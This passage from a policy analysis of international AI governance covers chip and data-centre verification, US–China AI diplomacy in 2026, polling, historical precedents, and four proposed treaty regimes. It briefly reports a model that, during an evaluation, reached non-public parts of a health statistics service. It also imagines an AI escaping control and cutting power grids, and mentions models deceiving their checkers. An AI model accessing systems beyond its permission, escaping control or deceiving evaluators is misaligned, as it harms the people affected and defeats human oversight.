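Governments could lower the limit each year. To keep the original margin, they would have to cut it from 100 to 12.5 in three years, which would bring in many more sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 use more than 0.1 megawatts. Alternatively, governments could slow the improvement in algorithms. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes doing both, by monitoring any group of more than 16 H100s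 and restricting some research. But inspectors would then have to police research as well as hardware, and would depend mostly on interviews and informants.

Training spread over many sites is harder to detect, because several sites of 5,000 chips might do the work of one large one. Scher and Thiergart would therefore rather track chips than search for buildings. They also doubt that methods designed for today's cheats would stop a superintelligent one.

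### What inspectors would learn

An inspector with enough access to check a data centre thoroughly could also steal from it. Its computers may hold a company's most valuable models and methods, or a government's military plans. Even a list of exact addresses would be useful to a rival considering sabotage. A government would be even more reluctant to show this information to a foreign power than Anthropic was to let METR publish its evidence.

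Some verification methods reveal much less than others. Timing a chip's replies reveals only its rough position. Checking limits on connections requires inspectors to see the cables but not the code. Checking recorded power patterns requires them to see the code once, and again whenever the work changes a lot. To limit leaks, inspectors could come from neutral countries, live on the site and have little contact with home.

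Repeating parts of a training run is the verification method that exposes the most secrets, because the inspectors' computers need the code, the data and the model. In principle, those computers could report only whether the training record was true and keep everything else secret. But it would be difficult to build computers that both sides trust. Beijing would suspect that American chips contained a backdoor, and Washington would suspect the same of Chinese chips. An AI inspector that read everything and reported only violations would raise the same suspicion.

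*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes checking everything that passes between a data centre's computers and the outside world, without a processor that both sides have to trust. If this method can withstand a determined state's attempts to defeat it, it would remove one of the main obstacles to checking data centres without exposing their secrets.

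Until such methods are ready, governments have to choose between secrecy and early verification. Scher and Thiergart are optimistic mainly because they think physical access can often replace missing technology. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted something similar when they let each other's inspectors watch the gates of their missile plants. But those inspectors could count the missiles coming out without knowing how to build them.

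### Is AI too diffuse to monitor?

Sceptics point out that AI is much harder to control than nuclear weapons. Uranium is radioactive and takes specialised plants to enrich, whereas AI chips are ordinary-looking electronics that companies ship by the million. People can copy a model in minutes, and anyone can already download good ones. A better training method may be simple enough for one researcher to remember. On this view, a treaty would restrain only the companies that obeyed it.

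The usual reply is that the chips come from very few places. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all of the world's most advanced processors and dominates the packaging that AI chips need. Three companies make the specialised memory for these chips, and only ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories that produce cutting-edge AI chips. Inspectors could follow every chip from there to a monitored data centre. If they could not track a factory's output, governments could halt production there. A secret replacement factory would be far too large and complicated to build at present.

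This is a good answer for new chips, because a country could not secretly build up the computing power for a training run much larger than any so far. It does not help with chips that have already disappeared into the resale market, or with models that are already public. The sceptics are wrong to conclude that nobody could find a site with 100,000 chips, though they are right that nobody could find every site with 100. How much it helps to find the large sites depends on how many chips a dangerous model needs, and that number is falling.

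The reply also depends on countries outside the treaty. A treaty between the United States and China would need inspectors in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, which gives those places some influence over its terms. China would also have to admit inspectors to its own chip factories. The supply chain may not stay so narrow, particularly if advanced AI helps engineers find other ways of making chips.

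## Political will and public support

Inspectors can visit a chip factory or a data centre only if the government there lets them in. Its leaders are unlikely to agree unless they expect transformative AI soon, trust the other side enough to start negotiating, and share some of its fears. They also need support at home. If they want most of the world to join, they will have to give countries without frontier AI a say.

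By December 2026, most Americans thought AI was moving too fast. The American and Chinese governments were talking about its risks, but neither had agreed to limit what its developers could build.

### What leaders expect

A president who thinks AI is an ordinary industry has no reason to spend years negotiating about it. Donald Trump clearly thinks it matters more than that. His administration has renamed AI "super intelligence", but the name is weak evidence of what officials expect, because federal agencies must now use it for all AI and the legal definition has not changed, according to *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) by the law firm Arnold & Porter.

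A leader who thinks AI is important may still not want an agreement. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports Trump's view that finishing ahead of China is what counts most in AI. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he was reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A leader who expects AI to decide the balance of power will want a deal only if he also thinks that his country might lose the race, or that the race might end badly for everyone.

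American technology leaders disagree about whether to slow AI development. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that in September Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk called for a slowdown, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive, wanted to press on. Trump rejected a slowdown because he feared China would gain an advantage.

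Xi Jinping's expectations are harder to determine. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account of their meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, quotes him as wanting the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. He might have had superintelligence in mind, or only drones and chatbots. If the analyst Kyle Chan is right that Chinese policymakers are not aiming at AGI, Xi would give up little by promising not to build superintelligence, though he might still refuse to admit the foreign inspectors needed to verify that promise.

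### Do Washington and Beijing fear the same things?

The US and Chinese governments both want humans to stay in control of AI and want to hear quickly about serious incidents. They overlap less on the details. Before the Shenzhen meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to discuss how to test advanced models before release. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China's public summary did not list this topic.

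Bessent sees China itself as part of the danger. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, in a television interview after the meeting, he called Chinese models used in cyberattacks "dangerous" and said the best defence was for American companies to stay ahead. Someone who believes this will see a treaty that shrinks the American lead as a risk in itself.

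The two governments might also disagree about what had happened in a particular case. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of OpenAI's models got into parts of an Australian health statistics service that were not open to the public. OpenAI says it has no evidence that the model reached individual patients' records. If a model had done the same to a Chinese ministry, American officials might have considered it an embarrassing accident, while Beijing might have suspected an American cyberattack. Christopher LaRoche made this point in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, EconoTimes reports, and argued that the two countries have no shared criteria for when an incident deserves a warning and no common understanding of how to respond.

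### How much trust there is

Trump and Xi have met often. Their Shenzhen meeting was their third of 2026, and they plan a fourth at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes hand-holding and a brief hug.

Three days before the hug, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September the talks on AI incidents had left out export controls, which probably made it easier to reach a small agreement. Negotiators could not leave export controls out of a treaty that limited AI, because its inspectors would count chips, and chips are probably what China would most want in return.

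Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, thinks cooperation could start with limited exchanges of technical information that give away nothing sensitive, but warns that distrust could get in the way. Whether leaders trust each other enough to go further depends on how much each thinks he would gain by winning alone. The more he expects to gain, the surer he must be that his rival will hold back too.

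### What Americans want

The Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research interviewed 2,140 American adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly and 8% thought too slowly. About a quarter thought the pace was about right.

Among Democrats, 76% said "too fast", compared with 54% of Republicans. The margin of error is 2.9 percentage points for the whole sample and larger for each party. If two-fifths of respondents were Republicans, the margin for them would be about 4.6 points, so it is likely but not certain that most Republicans agree.

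The pollsters also asked how important various goals should be in the government's approach to AI. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, give the results:

| Goal for the US government | Share calling it extremely or very important |
|---|---|
| Keep AI under human control | About 80% |
| Protect American workers | About 80% |
| Promote technological innovation | About half |
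| Compete with China | Slightly under half |

Far more people care strongly about human control than about beating China, which is encouraging for supporters of an agreement. But respondents rated each goal separately, so they didn't have to choose between them, and the poll included no question about a treaty. Someone who wants humans to control AI may think, as Bessent does, that an American lead is the way to achieve it.

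People who say AI is moving too fast may be worried about something a treaty would not address. A truck driver from rural Minnesota told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. Companies could build those without coming near superintelligence. Data centres became a prominent issue in the midterm elections, but a voter who objects to one near her home may have no view on international inspections.

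Few Americans trust politicians on AI. Only 31% approved of how Trump was dealing with it. When asked which party would handle it better, 23% chose the Democrats and 21% the Republicans, while 39% said neither could do a good job. A president who negotiated an AI treaty would therefore have trouble persuading the public to trust it. It may help that neither party has much of an advantage on the issue to defend.

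The United States can ratify a treaty only with support from both parties, because two-thirds of senators must approve it and neither party holds that many seats. The Senate has still not approved the Law of the Sea Convention, even after it was changed in 1994. A president can make an executive agreement without the Senate, but the next president can abandon it, as happened with the Iran nuclear deal. Xi faces no such vote because no legislature can overrule him, which also means that none could stop him or a successor from abandoning the agreement.

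The poll suggests that American voters would tolerate an agreement a president wanted, but it gives little reason to think they would force an unwilling president to make one.

### A voice for countries without frontier AI

On 23 November, a special summit on AI safety in Barbados ended with the Bridgetown Call to Action. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants wanted an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. They also proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies set up shared regional pools of AI chips so that every country has a basic supply of computing power.

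A treaty could meet both demands. Like the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, it could reward restraint with access to technology, by offering countries that accept inspections a share of a regional chip pool. Inspectors would probably find one large pool easier to check than chips scattered across dozens of countries.

António Guterres, the secretary-general of the United Nations, told the Security Council the next day that most states had had little say in the technologies that would shape their futures. The General Assembly set up two bodies in August 2025 that are meant to help with this, though neither can make binding rules. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), Guterres described the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI as giving all countries the same evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance as giving each country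 a voice.

The United States objects to giving international bodies more power over AI. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, responded to the September agreement with China by writing that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Washington has also asked the G20 not to govern AI, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). China's foreign ministry, by contrast, wants the UN to be the main channel for AI governance, with its dialogue with the United States alongside it (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026).

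China's position will appeal to countries that have no other way to take part. China also risks little by holding it, because it can veto any binding Security Council decision and knows that Washington opposes a larger UN role.

The United States has offered some countries a different kind of membership through the San Francisco Declaration on protecting the AI supply chain, which it signed on 15 November. The other signatories are Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). Officials expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to follow. The declaration covers ports and energy systems as well as chips and sets up five working groups, according to a Chinese news report (观察者网, 2026, *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进*). It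 creates no common list of controlled technologies and no binding export controls. China's foreign ministry responded that countries should not form closed and exclusive circles in AI.

If Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands treat the security of this supply chain as a responsibility they share with the United States, any threat they make to withhold chips or chip-making machines becomes less believable. They would gain regular access to American officials, which could be useful, but the declaration gives them no say over what American companies build.

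### What governments had agreed by December 2026

According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry said China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in the United States in September. At those talks, Bessent proposed a system for warning each other about AI incidents that threaten national security. Within a week, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to create a warning channel and continue the dialogue. Some people compare the channel to the Cold War "red telephone".

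*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical. The White House said the two sides had agreed to say "super intelligence", but the Chinese text still uses "AI". Both texts describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits, and neither mentions limits on development. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) adds that the governments promised to speed up work on military crisis communications. Analysts thought these steps mattered because the new working groups might stop disputes from escalating.

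The next session was due in November, but two days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the governments had not announced a date. There seems to be no public report of a separate session since, so the clearest result so far is the agreement to create the channel. As of 17 November, neither government had publicly explained who would staff it, what would count as an incident, or what either side should do after a warning.

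According to Bessent, Trump and Xi also reached an agreement in Shenzhen on military AI. In the same interview, he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The second version would allow AI to conduct small operations alone. The official Chinese account does not mention a military agreement, only Xi's remark about human control. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

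Even a precise commitment to human control would be hard to check, because an outsider cannot easily tell whether an officer considered an AI's list of targets for an hour or approved it in two seconds. In 2024, Presidents Xi and Biden had agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Extending that principle to other forces is progress if both governments mean the same thing by it.

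The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and American companies signed on 29 September, is a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. No foreign government is a party to the accord. It could still help a later treaty, because a country whose companies are used to outside audits would find international inspections less of a shock. But auditors may hesitate to criticise the companies that pay them, and a Chinese official would have no particular reason to believe their reports.

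Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026). The United States and China, the two most important governments, did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta.

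At the end of the Barbados summit, Guterres asked all countries to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. He suggested starting with shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. The Express Tribune calls international regulation "little more than a pipe dream" while the United States and China compete. Guterres will also leave office at the end of December, and the UN had not chosen his successor when he spoke. If countries met his deadline, the framework would be ready in November 2027, about when the AI Futures Project's forecasters expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers.

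The table lists the agreements and calls in order of date.

| Agreement or call | Who agreed | Does it bind? | Does it limit capabilities? | Does anyone check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue (August 2025) | UN member states | They make no binding rules | No | The panel assesses evidence but inspects nobody |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel (September 2026) | The United States and China | No | No | No |
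| White House Accord (29 September) | The US government and American companies | No | No known limit | Auditors whom the companies hire |
| Paris Call (9 November) | Six countries and ten companies | No | No | Outside testers, "where appropriate" |
| San Francisco Declaration (15 November) | The United States and nine partners | It creates no binding export controls | No | Working groups, but no known inspections |
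| Understanding on military AI (19 November) | Trump and Xi, according to Bessent | No known text | No; it restricts one use | No known method |
| Bridgetown Call (23 November) | Participants in the summit | No | No | No |
| Guterres's request (23 November) | Nobody yet | Not yet | Countries would have to decide | He wants independent oversight |

None of these comes close to the early regime its supporters have in mind. The two governments that could do most to limit frontier AI have promised to talk, to warn each other and to keep humans involved in military decisions. The countries that want to go further have little frontier AI of their own to limit. Still, the agreements of autumn 2026 are evidence that Washington and Beijing can agree on something about AI while they compete.

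### Does it take a crisis?

The September agreement followed weeks of warnings from prominent people in technology and politics, but no catastrophe. Warnings may get governments to talk, but many people doubt that warnings alone will make them accept limits, and expect real agreement only after something has gone badly wrong.

There is some historical evidence that a near-disaster can create the political will for an agreement. In October 1962 the Cuban missile crisis brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. The two countries agreed to set up a hotline the following June, and in August they signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground.

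The Chernobyl disaster is a closer precedent for the AI incident channel. When the reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing publicly for more than two days, and by then Swedish monitors had detected the radiation. By September, governments had completed a convention requiring states to report nuclear accidents that could affect other countries. They worked quickly partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had published guidelines in 1985 on reporting such accidents.

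A promise to report accidents is much easier to give than a promise to stop building something. The superpowers did not agree to limit their long-range missiles until 1972, almost ten years after the Cuban missile crisis. Some disasters lead to agreement only after years. Governments adopted a pandemic treaty only in May 2025, more than five years after COVID-19 appeared, and the United States took no part.

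Governments may have less time to respond to an AI accident than they had after Chernobyl. They needed five months to reach agreement then, and if AI research were moving ten times faster than today, five months would contain more than four years of progress at the present rate. A frightening accident is also more likely to come from a very capable system than from a weak one. It may therefore happen only when the leading state is already close to a decisive advantage and has little reason to bargain. The bombing of Hiroshima frightened the whole world, but it also showed that one country alone had the atomic bomb. The Baruch Plan to put atomic energy under international control was proposed ten months later and failed.

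A crisis can also start a race, as Sputnik did. An AI disaster may show how powerful the technology is as well as how dangerous, though people who expect a disaster to bring governments together usually imagine one that shows the danger. Suppose an AI system escapes its developers' control and shuts down the electricity supply of several countries. Governments would learn to fear such systems, but their generals would also learn what a controllable one could do to an enemy. An accident could therefore increase both of the fears in Roussel and colleagues' model, the one that makes states pause and the one that makes them race.

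Support for stricter rules would then depend largely on whether governments agreed about the cause. If Washington and Beijing both concluded that the system had escaped, each would have some reason to support such rules. But if Beijing thought the escape was a cover story for an American attack, it would want a weapon of its own. The missing details of the incident channel matter because a warning from a trusted official within an hour, with evidence Chinese engineers could check, might decide which conclusion Beijing reached.

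Governments can agree to act before a disaster, as they did with the ozone treaty. Scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed to cut the chemicals responsible, based on a clear measurement and a plausible forecast of harm. Agreement was easier there than it would be for transformative AI, because companies could develop substitutes for the chemicals and no country hoped to gain global dominance by producing them.

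The closest equivalent for AI would be a test result that experts in both countries accepted, such as repeated proof that leading models deceive the people who check them. The UN's scientific panel could help establish such a result if companies gave it access to their models. This result would be a much better basis for agreement than a disaster, because nobody would have to die first and the lead might still be small.

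Governments can prepare for a crisis by drafting terms they would be willing to sign and deciding in advance who would negotiate, though they cannot control when it comes or what their rivals will learn from it. The United States and China could begin by agreeing on what counts as an incident.

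## Proposed regimes compared

Four published proposals differ widely on who may build superintelligence. In the first, an American-led consortium would build AGI under joint supervision. In the second, the United States and China would lead a worldwide ban. In the third, companies would go on building AI while people and governments everywhere bought shares in them. In the fourth, states would sign a convention of general principles and add binding rules later. A shared definition of an AI incident would help the United States and China avoid a misunderstanding, but it would not settle that question.

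### How Intelsat's members shared power

In 1962 Congress passed a law to create COMSAT, a private company that would work with other countries to set up a global satellite network. The United States had the money and technology to build the network alone, but according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), it decided to share the network before consulting any other government. It wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, and it feared that the telephone company AT&T would build a private monopoly that ignored poor countries. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, realised they lacked the technology, and negotiated for the best terms they could get.

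The members signed interim agreements in August 1964, two years after the law passed. Votes depended on how much each country was likely to use the system. This gave the United States 60.1% of the vote, and the rules for new members kept its share from ever falling below 50.5%. But fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5% beyond the American votes. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so the United States needed some European support. If members still disagreed about a budget, contract or launch after 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5%, and the Europeans could no longer block the decision. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

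In return for these terms, the United States promised to renegotiate them. Talks on permanent terms began in 1969, and the final agreement opened for signature in 1971 and took effect in 1973. It capped the American vote at 40%, however much the country used the satellites, and moved management from COMSAT to Intelsat itself by 1979.

The United States, then the leader in satellites, did give up its majority after promising to renegotiate, but everyone had expected its lead to shrink. It cared most about early decisions, such as which orbit to use, and was willing to lose influence afterwards. Forethought acknowledges that the United States might be less willing to make the same trade if its lead in AGI were growing.

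### Intelsat for AGI

The founders in MacAskill's version, which Forethought published in January 2026, would be New Zealand and the eight countries in the coalition of democracies described earlier. Other countries, including China, could join later. Taiwan would not be a founder, despite its chip factories, because its absence might make it easier for China to join.

The project would hire one or more AI companies to build AGI and eventually superintelligence. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, so that it would be far enough ahead to slow down at dangerous moments. Members would need the project's approval to train a model outside it with more than 10²⁷ operations (individual calculations by chips), and the project would also have to check that the new model could not do much to automate AI research.

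Countries outside the project would be in good standing if they respected the same limit and did not attack members. They could buy access to the project's AI and trade in products made with it, and members would promise not to use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries in good standing would also share 10% of the project's equity, half of it divided equally and half by population. If about 180 countries qualified, Kenya would own roughly 0.07%. Countries that did not qualify would lose all AI-related trade.

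Votes are proportional to equity. The United States holds 52%, the eight other founders share 15%, and the project sells 23% in stages. Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States can pass or block them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds. These include which company to hire, what limits to put on the AI's values, when to deploy a model and whether to amend the treaty. Together the founders hold 67%, a third of a percentage point more than they need. If countries buy all the shares on sale, any founder with more than a third of a percentage point can therefore block a major decision by siding with all the non-founders.

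Companies can buy shares too, but they get no votes, and this changes the balance.

| Who holds the 23% on sale | US share of votes | Share of all nine founders | Extra points the US needs for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | 52% | 67% | 14.7 |
| Half countries, half companies | 58.8% | 75.7% | 7 |
| Companies, or nobody yet | 67.5% | 87% | None |

In the bottom row, the United States has two-thirds of the votes by itself, and all the other countries together cannot block it. This happens once companies hold at least 22 of the 23 points. If unsold shares carry no votes, the project would also begin this way, when members would be choosing a developer and deciding what values the AI should have.

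The table assumes that countries in good standing can vote with their 10%. They may not be able to, because the draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership. If they can't, the United States would need only 8 more points even if countries bought everything on sale.

MacAskill's summary of the plan includes a much stronger safeguard, requiring that two-thirds of the founders also agree to any major decision. The United States would then need at least five partners. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which MacAskill chose for their role in making chips, could together block something that all five English-speaking founders wanted. But the draft treaty attached to the plan omits this condition and requires only two-thirds of the votes, an omission that matters more to America's partners than any of the percentages.

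Even with the safeguard, the partners could not punish the United States, because enforcing the treaty is a major decision, which the United States could veto. The partners would have to rely on the off-switches in the data centres and on the encryption of the models, which nobody could unlock without six of the nine founders.

The plan might create the danger it is meant to prevent, because it would speed up AI and give one organisation, mostly under one government, a monopoly on AGI. Forethought accepts faster progress in exchange for being able to stop and start, and concedes that well-regulated private companies might concentrate power less. MacAskill replies that the partners would demand checks on the project, and that few leaders of democracies want to be dictators. This is a good argument for preferring the plan to a purely American government project, but it is weaker if the realistic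 alternative is several competing companies, because the plan would then remove rivals that already limit each other.

The treaty is meant to be temporary. Members would agree on permanent terms within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever came sooner. If superintelligence followed AGI quickly, five years would be far too long to wait.

### A ban led by Washington and Beijing

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* contains a full draft treaty by researchers at MIRI. It would limit the computing that goes into each new model:

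- **Up to 10²² operations:** anyone may train the model without permission. Sixteen H100s would take about a week.
- **From 10²² to 10²⁴:** American and Chinese inspectors must both be present and both approve, and the developer may use only techniques on an approved list.
- **Above 10²⁴:** nobody may train the model, apart from exceptions for safe uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

Developers could also use no more than 10²³ operations to improve an existing model. The main limit is a thousand times lower than MacAskill's and below the 3 × 10²⁴ operations used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in August 2025.

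That margin has probably disappeared. The researchers cite a historical trend in which the computing needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a training run at the legal limit of 10²⁴ operations in December 2026 would achieve about as much as 4 × 10²⁴ operations did when they wrote the draft. The draft also bans research into better training methods because of this trend. Without that ban, after ten years 10²⁴ operations would achieve as much as about 6 × 10²⁸ did at the start.

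The draft lets people keep using existing models, which in 2025 seemed too weak to contribute much to AI research. The recent speed-up at Anthropic suggests this is no longer true. A treaty signed now might therefore also have to control the use of existing models, which would be much harder for inspectors to check than training.

Every country could join, but the United States and China would run the agreement. They would be the only initial members of an Executive Council, which would act only if all its members agreed. Its technical body could change a limit for 30 days in an emergency, after which the council would have to approve the change. The council could also amend the treaty. A country such as Brazil would therefore consent once, when it joined, and the United States and China could then change its obligations without asking again.

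The need for consensus also lets each of the two leaders block action against itself. China could veto a surprise inspection of a Chinese site, and the council could not declare the United States in breach unless the United States agreed. The draft relies on each country's intelligence service to detect violations by the other, and gives both services everything the technical body learns. If either country found a secret project, it could sanction the offender or, as a last resort, use force.

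Treaty members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to non-members. If a non-member tried to build superintelligence, any member could sabotage the project, seize its chips or bomb its data centres, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. The attacker would have to explain its reasons publicly and stop once the threat was over. A country could withdraw from the treaty after 12 months' notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large clusters of chips, and members could still attack it if it later tried to build superintelligence.

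This is by far the greatest restraint on the leader in any of the four designs, and it is hard to imagine a government accepting it today. The researchers agree, but reply that political leaders would act if they understood the risk, since even a 10% chance of human extinction should be enough. That is a reason for them to sign, but it doesn't explain what would persuade them to.

The staged version of the plan is better. The United States and China would begin by promising not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other vital services. They would then exchange confidential annual reports on their most dangerous systems and warn each other before very large training runs. They would accept limits only after testing ways to verify compliance. The dialogue and warning channel the two governments agreed to in September 2026 fit the early stages quite well, though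 neither government has accepted any of the later ones.

Critics also fear that a system for tracking chips and researchers would help authoritarian governments. Its proponents answer that the present course could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence, which would be a greater threat to freedom. They are probably right if someone can build and control superintelligence soon. If not, the surveillance would be hard to justify, because it would guard against something that was not about to happen.

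### Shares for everyone

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes something much closer to the present arrangement. One or more companies would build AGI, and people, pension funds and governments around the world could buy shares in them. Each company's home government would regulate it and could stop it from releasing a dangerous product. That government would also promise not to nationalise the company, tax away its profits or force foreigners to sell their shares.

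China and other rivals could invest in the company, with each country perhaps limited to 20%. Bostrom hopes this would give their leaders and their rich and influential citizens a reason to want the company to succeed. They might then be a little less eager to race or sabotage it.

Shareholders' voting power could differ greatly from their share of ownership. In Bostrom's example, an ordinary share carries one vote and other kinds carry 10 or 1,000. Everyone could buy ordinary shares, but only citizens of countries that accepted a framework for responsible AI could buy the kinds with more votes. If the company issued a million ordinary shares and a thousand shares with 1,000 votes each, the owners of that thousand would have 0.1% of the company and half the votes.

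Bostrom argues that this would still be fairer than an American government project, which would shut out the 95.8% of people who live elsewhere. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and close to 1 if one person has everything. If all Americans owned equal parts of a national project and nobody else owned any, the global coefficient would be 0.96. For company shares it is perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, but that measures only ownership, and control could be far more unequal if some shares carried 1,000 votes. A Kenyan farmer with no savings would have no say under either plan, unless her government or a charity bought shares on her behalf.

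Bostrom's most original argument is that American law gives foreign shareholders better protection than it gives treaty partners. Congress can override a treaty by passing a later law, and the other country then has no remedy in American courts. Britain helped build the atomic bomb, and in 1943 and 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill signed agreements that included continued cooperation after the war, but Congress cut Britain off in 1946. By contrast, the American constitution requires the government to pay compensation for property it takes, and foreign shareholders can sue.

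The injured party may not want compensation, though. In 1877 the United States took the Black Hills from the Sioux, in breach of a treaty. The Supreme Court upheld compensation of about $100 million in 1980, but the Sioux have refused the money, now worth around $2 billion, because they want the land back. A country that lost its say over superintelligence might likewise want that say back rather than money. If an American government controlled a decisive advantage, enforcing the judgment would also depend on whether that government was willing to obey its own courts.

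China's security is a bigger problem for the plan. A fifth of the profits would not protect China from American weapons designed by the same company, so China would have good reason to go on building its own AI. Bostrom accepts this, and says investment alone is certainly not enough to make rivals give up today. He argues that China would have even more reason to race against a secret government project. That is probably true, and it makes open investment a sensible addition to other agreements, but not much of a substitute for them.

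Some readers objected that the plan would hand enormous fortunes to founders and early investors who had made the world more dangerous. Bostrom replied that governments should be slow to confiscate what people earned under the existing rules, but could raise taxes on extreme gains, for example by adding an extra 10% tax on gains above $1 trillion.

### Principles first, limits later

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the Canadian think tank Centre for International Governance Innovation, proposes an agreement modelled on the United Nations climate convention. States would first agree on broad aims, such as sharing AI's benefits, reducing its global risks and making legitimate decisions about its future. A regular conference of all the parties would then negotiate separate protocols, which each country could choose to join.

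A protocol on safety would come first. It would sort AI systems into four tiers:

| Risk to the world | Rule |
|---|---|
| Negligible | Each country decides for itself |
| Manageable | Developers need a national licence that meets common standards |
| Tolerable | Only an international joint laboratory may build or run the system |
| Unacceptable | Nobody may build it until the risk falls |

A council would take the main political decisions, with a scientific commission to advise it and an agency to monitor compliance. A core group of countries could adopt the protocol first, but it is meant to apply to everyone, since a dangerous system built anywhere could harm people everywhere.

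The tiers are flexible because governments would not have to guess now which systems will be dangerous, but somebody would have to measure the risk. Cass-Beggs and colleagues point out that nuclear plants usually have to keep the chance of severe core damage below one in 10,000 a year. Engineers can estimate that chance from decades of experience with reactors, but nobody can estimate the danger of a new kind of AI nearly as well. If a company wanted to release a model, its government would be tempted to argue for a lower tier, and that argument would often be hard to disprove.

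There is a strong argument for agreeing early to the convention's terms on sharing benefits, similar to the insurance argument. Companies are more likely to promise to share huge profits before they have made any. Under one such proposal, the Windfall Clause, they would donate all profits above a set level, such as 1% of the world's economic output. This promise costs little while nobody expects to pay, though it might be hard to enforce later.

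The climate precedent is discouraging. States adopted the climate convention in 1992 and the Kyoto Protocol, which set binding targets, in 1997. The protocol did not take effect until 2005, and the United States never ratified it. A similar delay for AI could outlast the race. Cass-Beggs and colleagues reply that governments can negotiate the most urgent protocol straight away, and that every country has an interest in avoiding catastrophe. The ozone regime shows that this can work, but the safety protocol would be much more demanding for the leading state, which would have to hand its most powerful systems to a joint laboratory.

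### Which design suits which future?

The designs that include the most people tend to ask the least of the leader at first.

| Design | Whose consent counts | How soon it could start | What restrains the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI | Mainly nine governments | About two years, if Intelsat is a guide | Partners' votes, off-switches and encryption |
| Superintelligence agreement | Every member when it joins, then mainly two governments | Only after a large change in political will | A ban, Chinese inspectors and the threat of force |
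| Open global investment | Host governments and shareholders, weighted by votes | It partly exists already | Regulators, shareholders and courts |
| Framework convention | Potentially every state | Principles fairly soon, limits perhaps much later | Only the protocols it accepts |

If a decisive advantage is only a year or two away, none of these designs is ready for it. Intelsat took two years, which was quick, and its members were not negotiating over who might dominate the world. A framework convention would have produced little beyond principles by then. Open investment would be in place, but it would give other countries little power over whoever gained the advantage.

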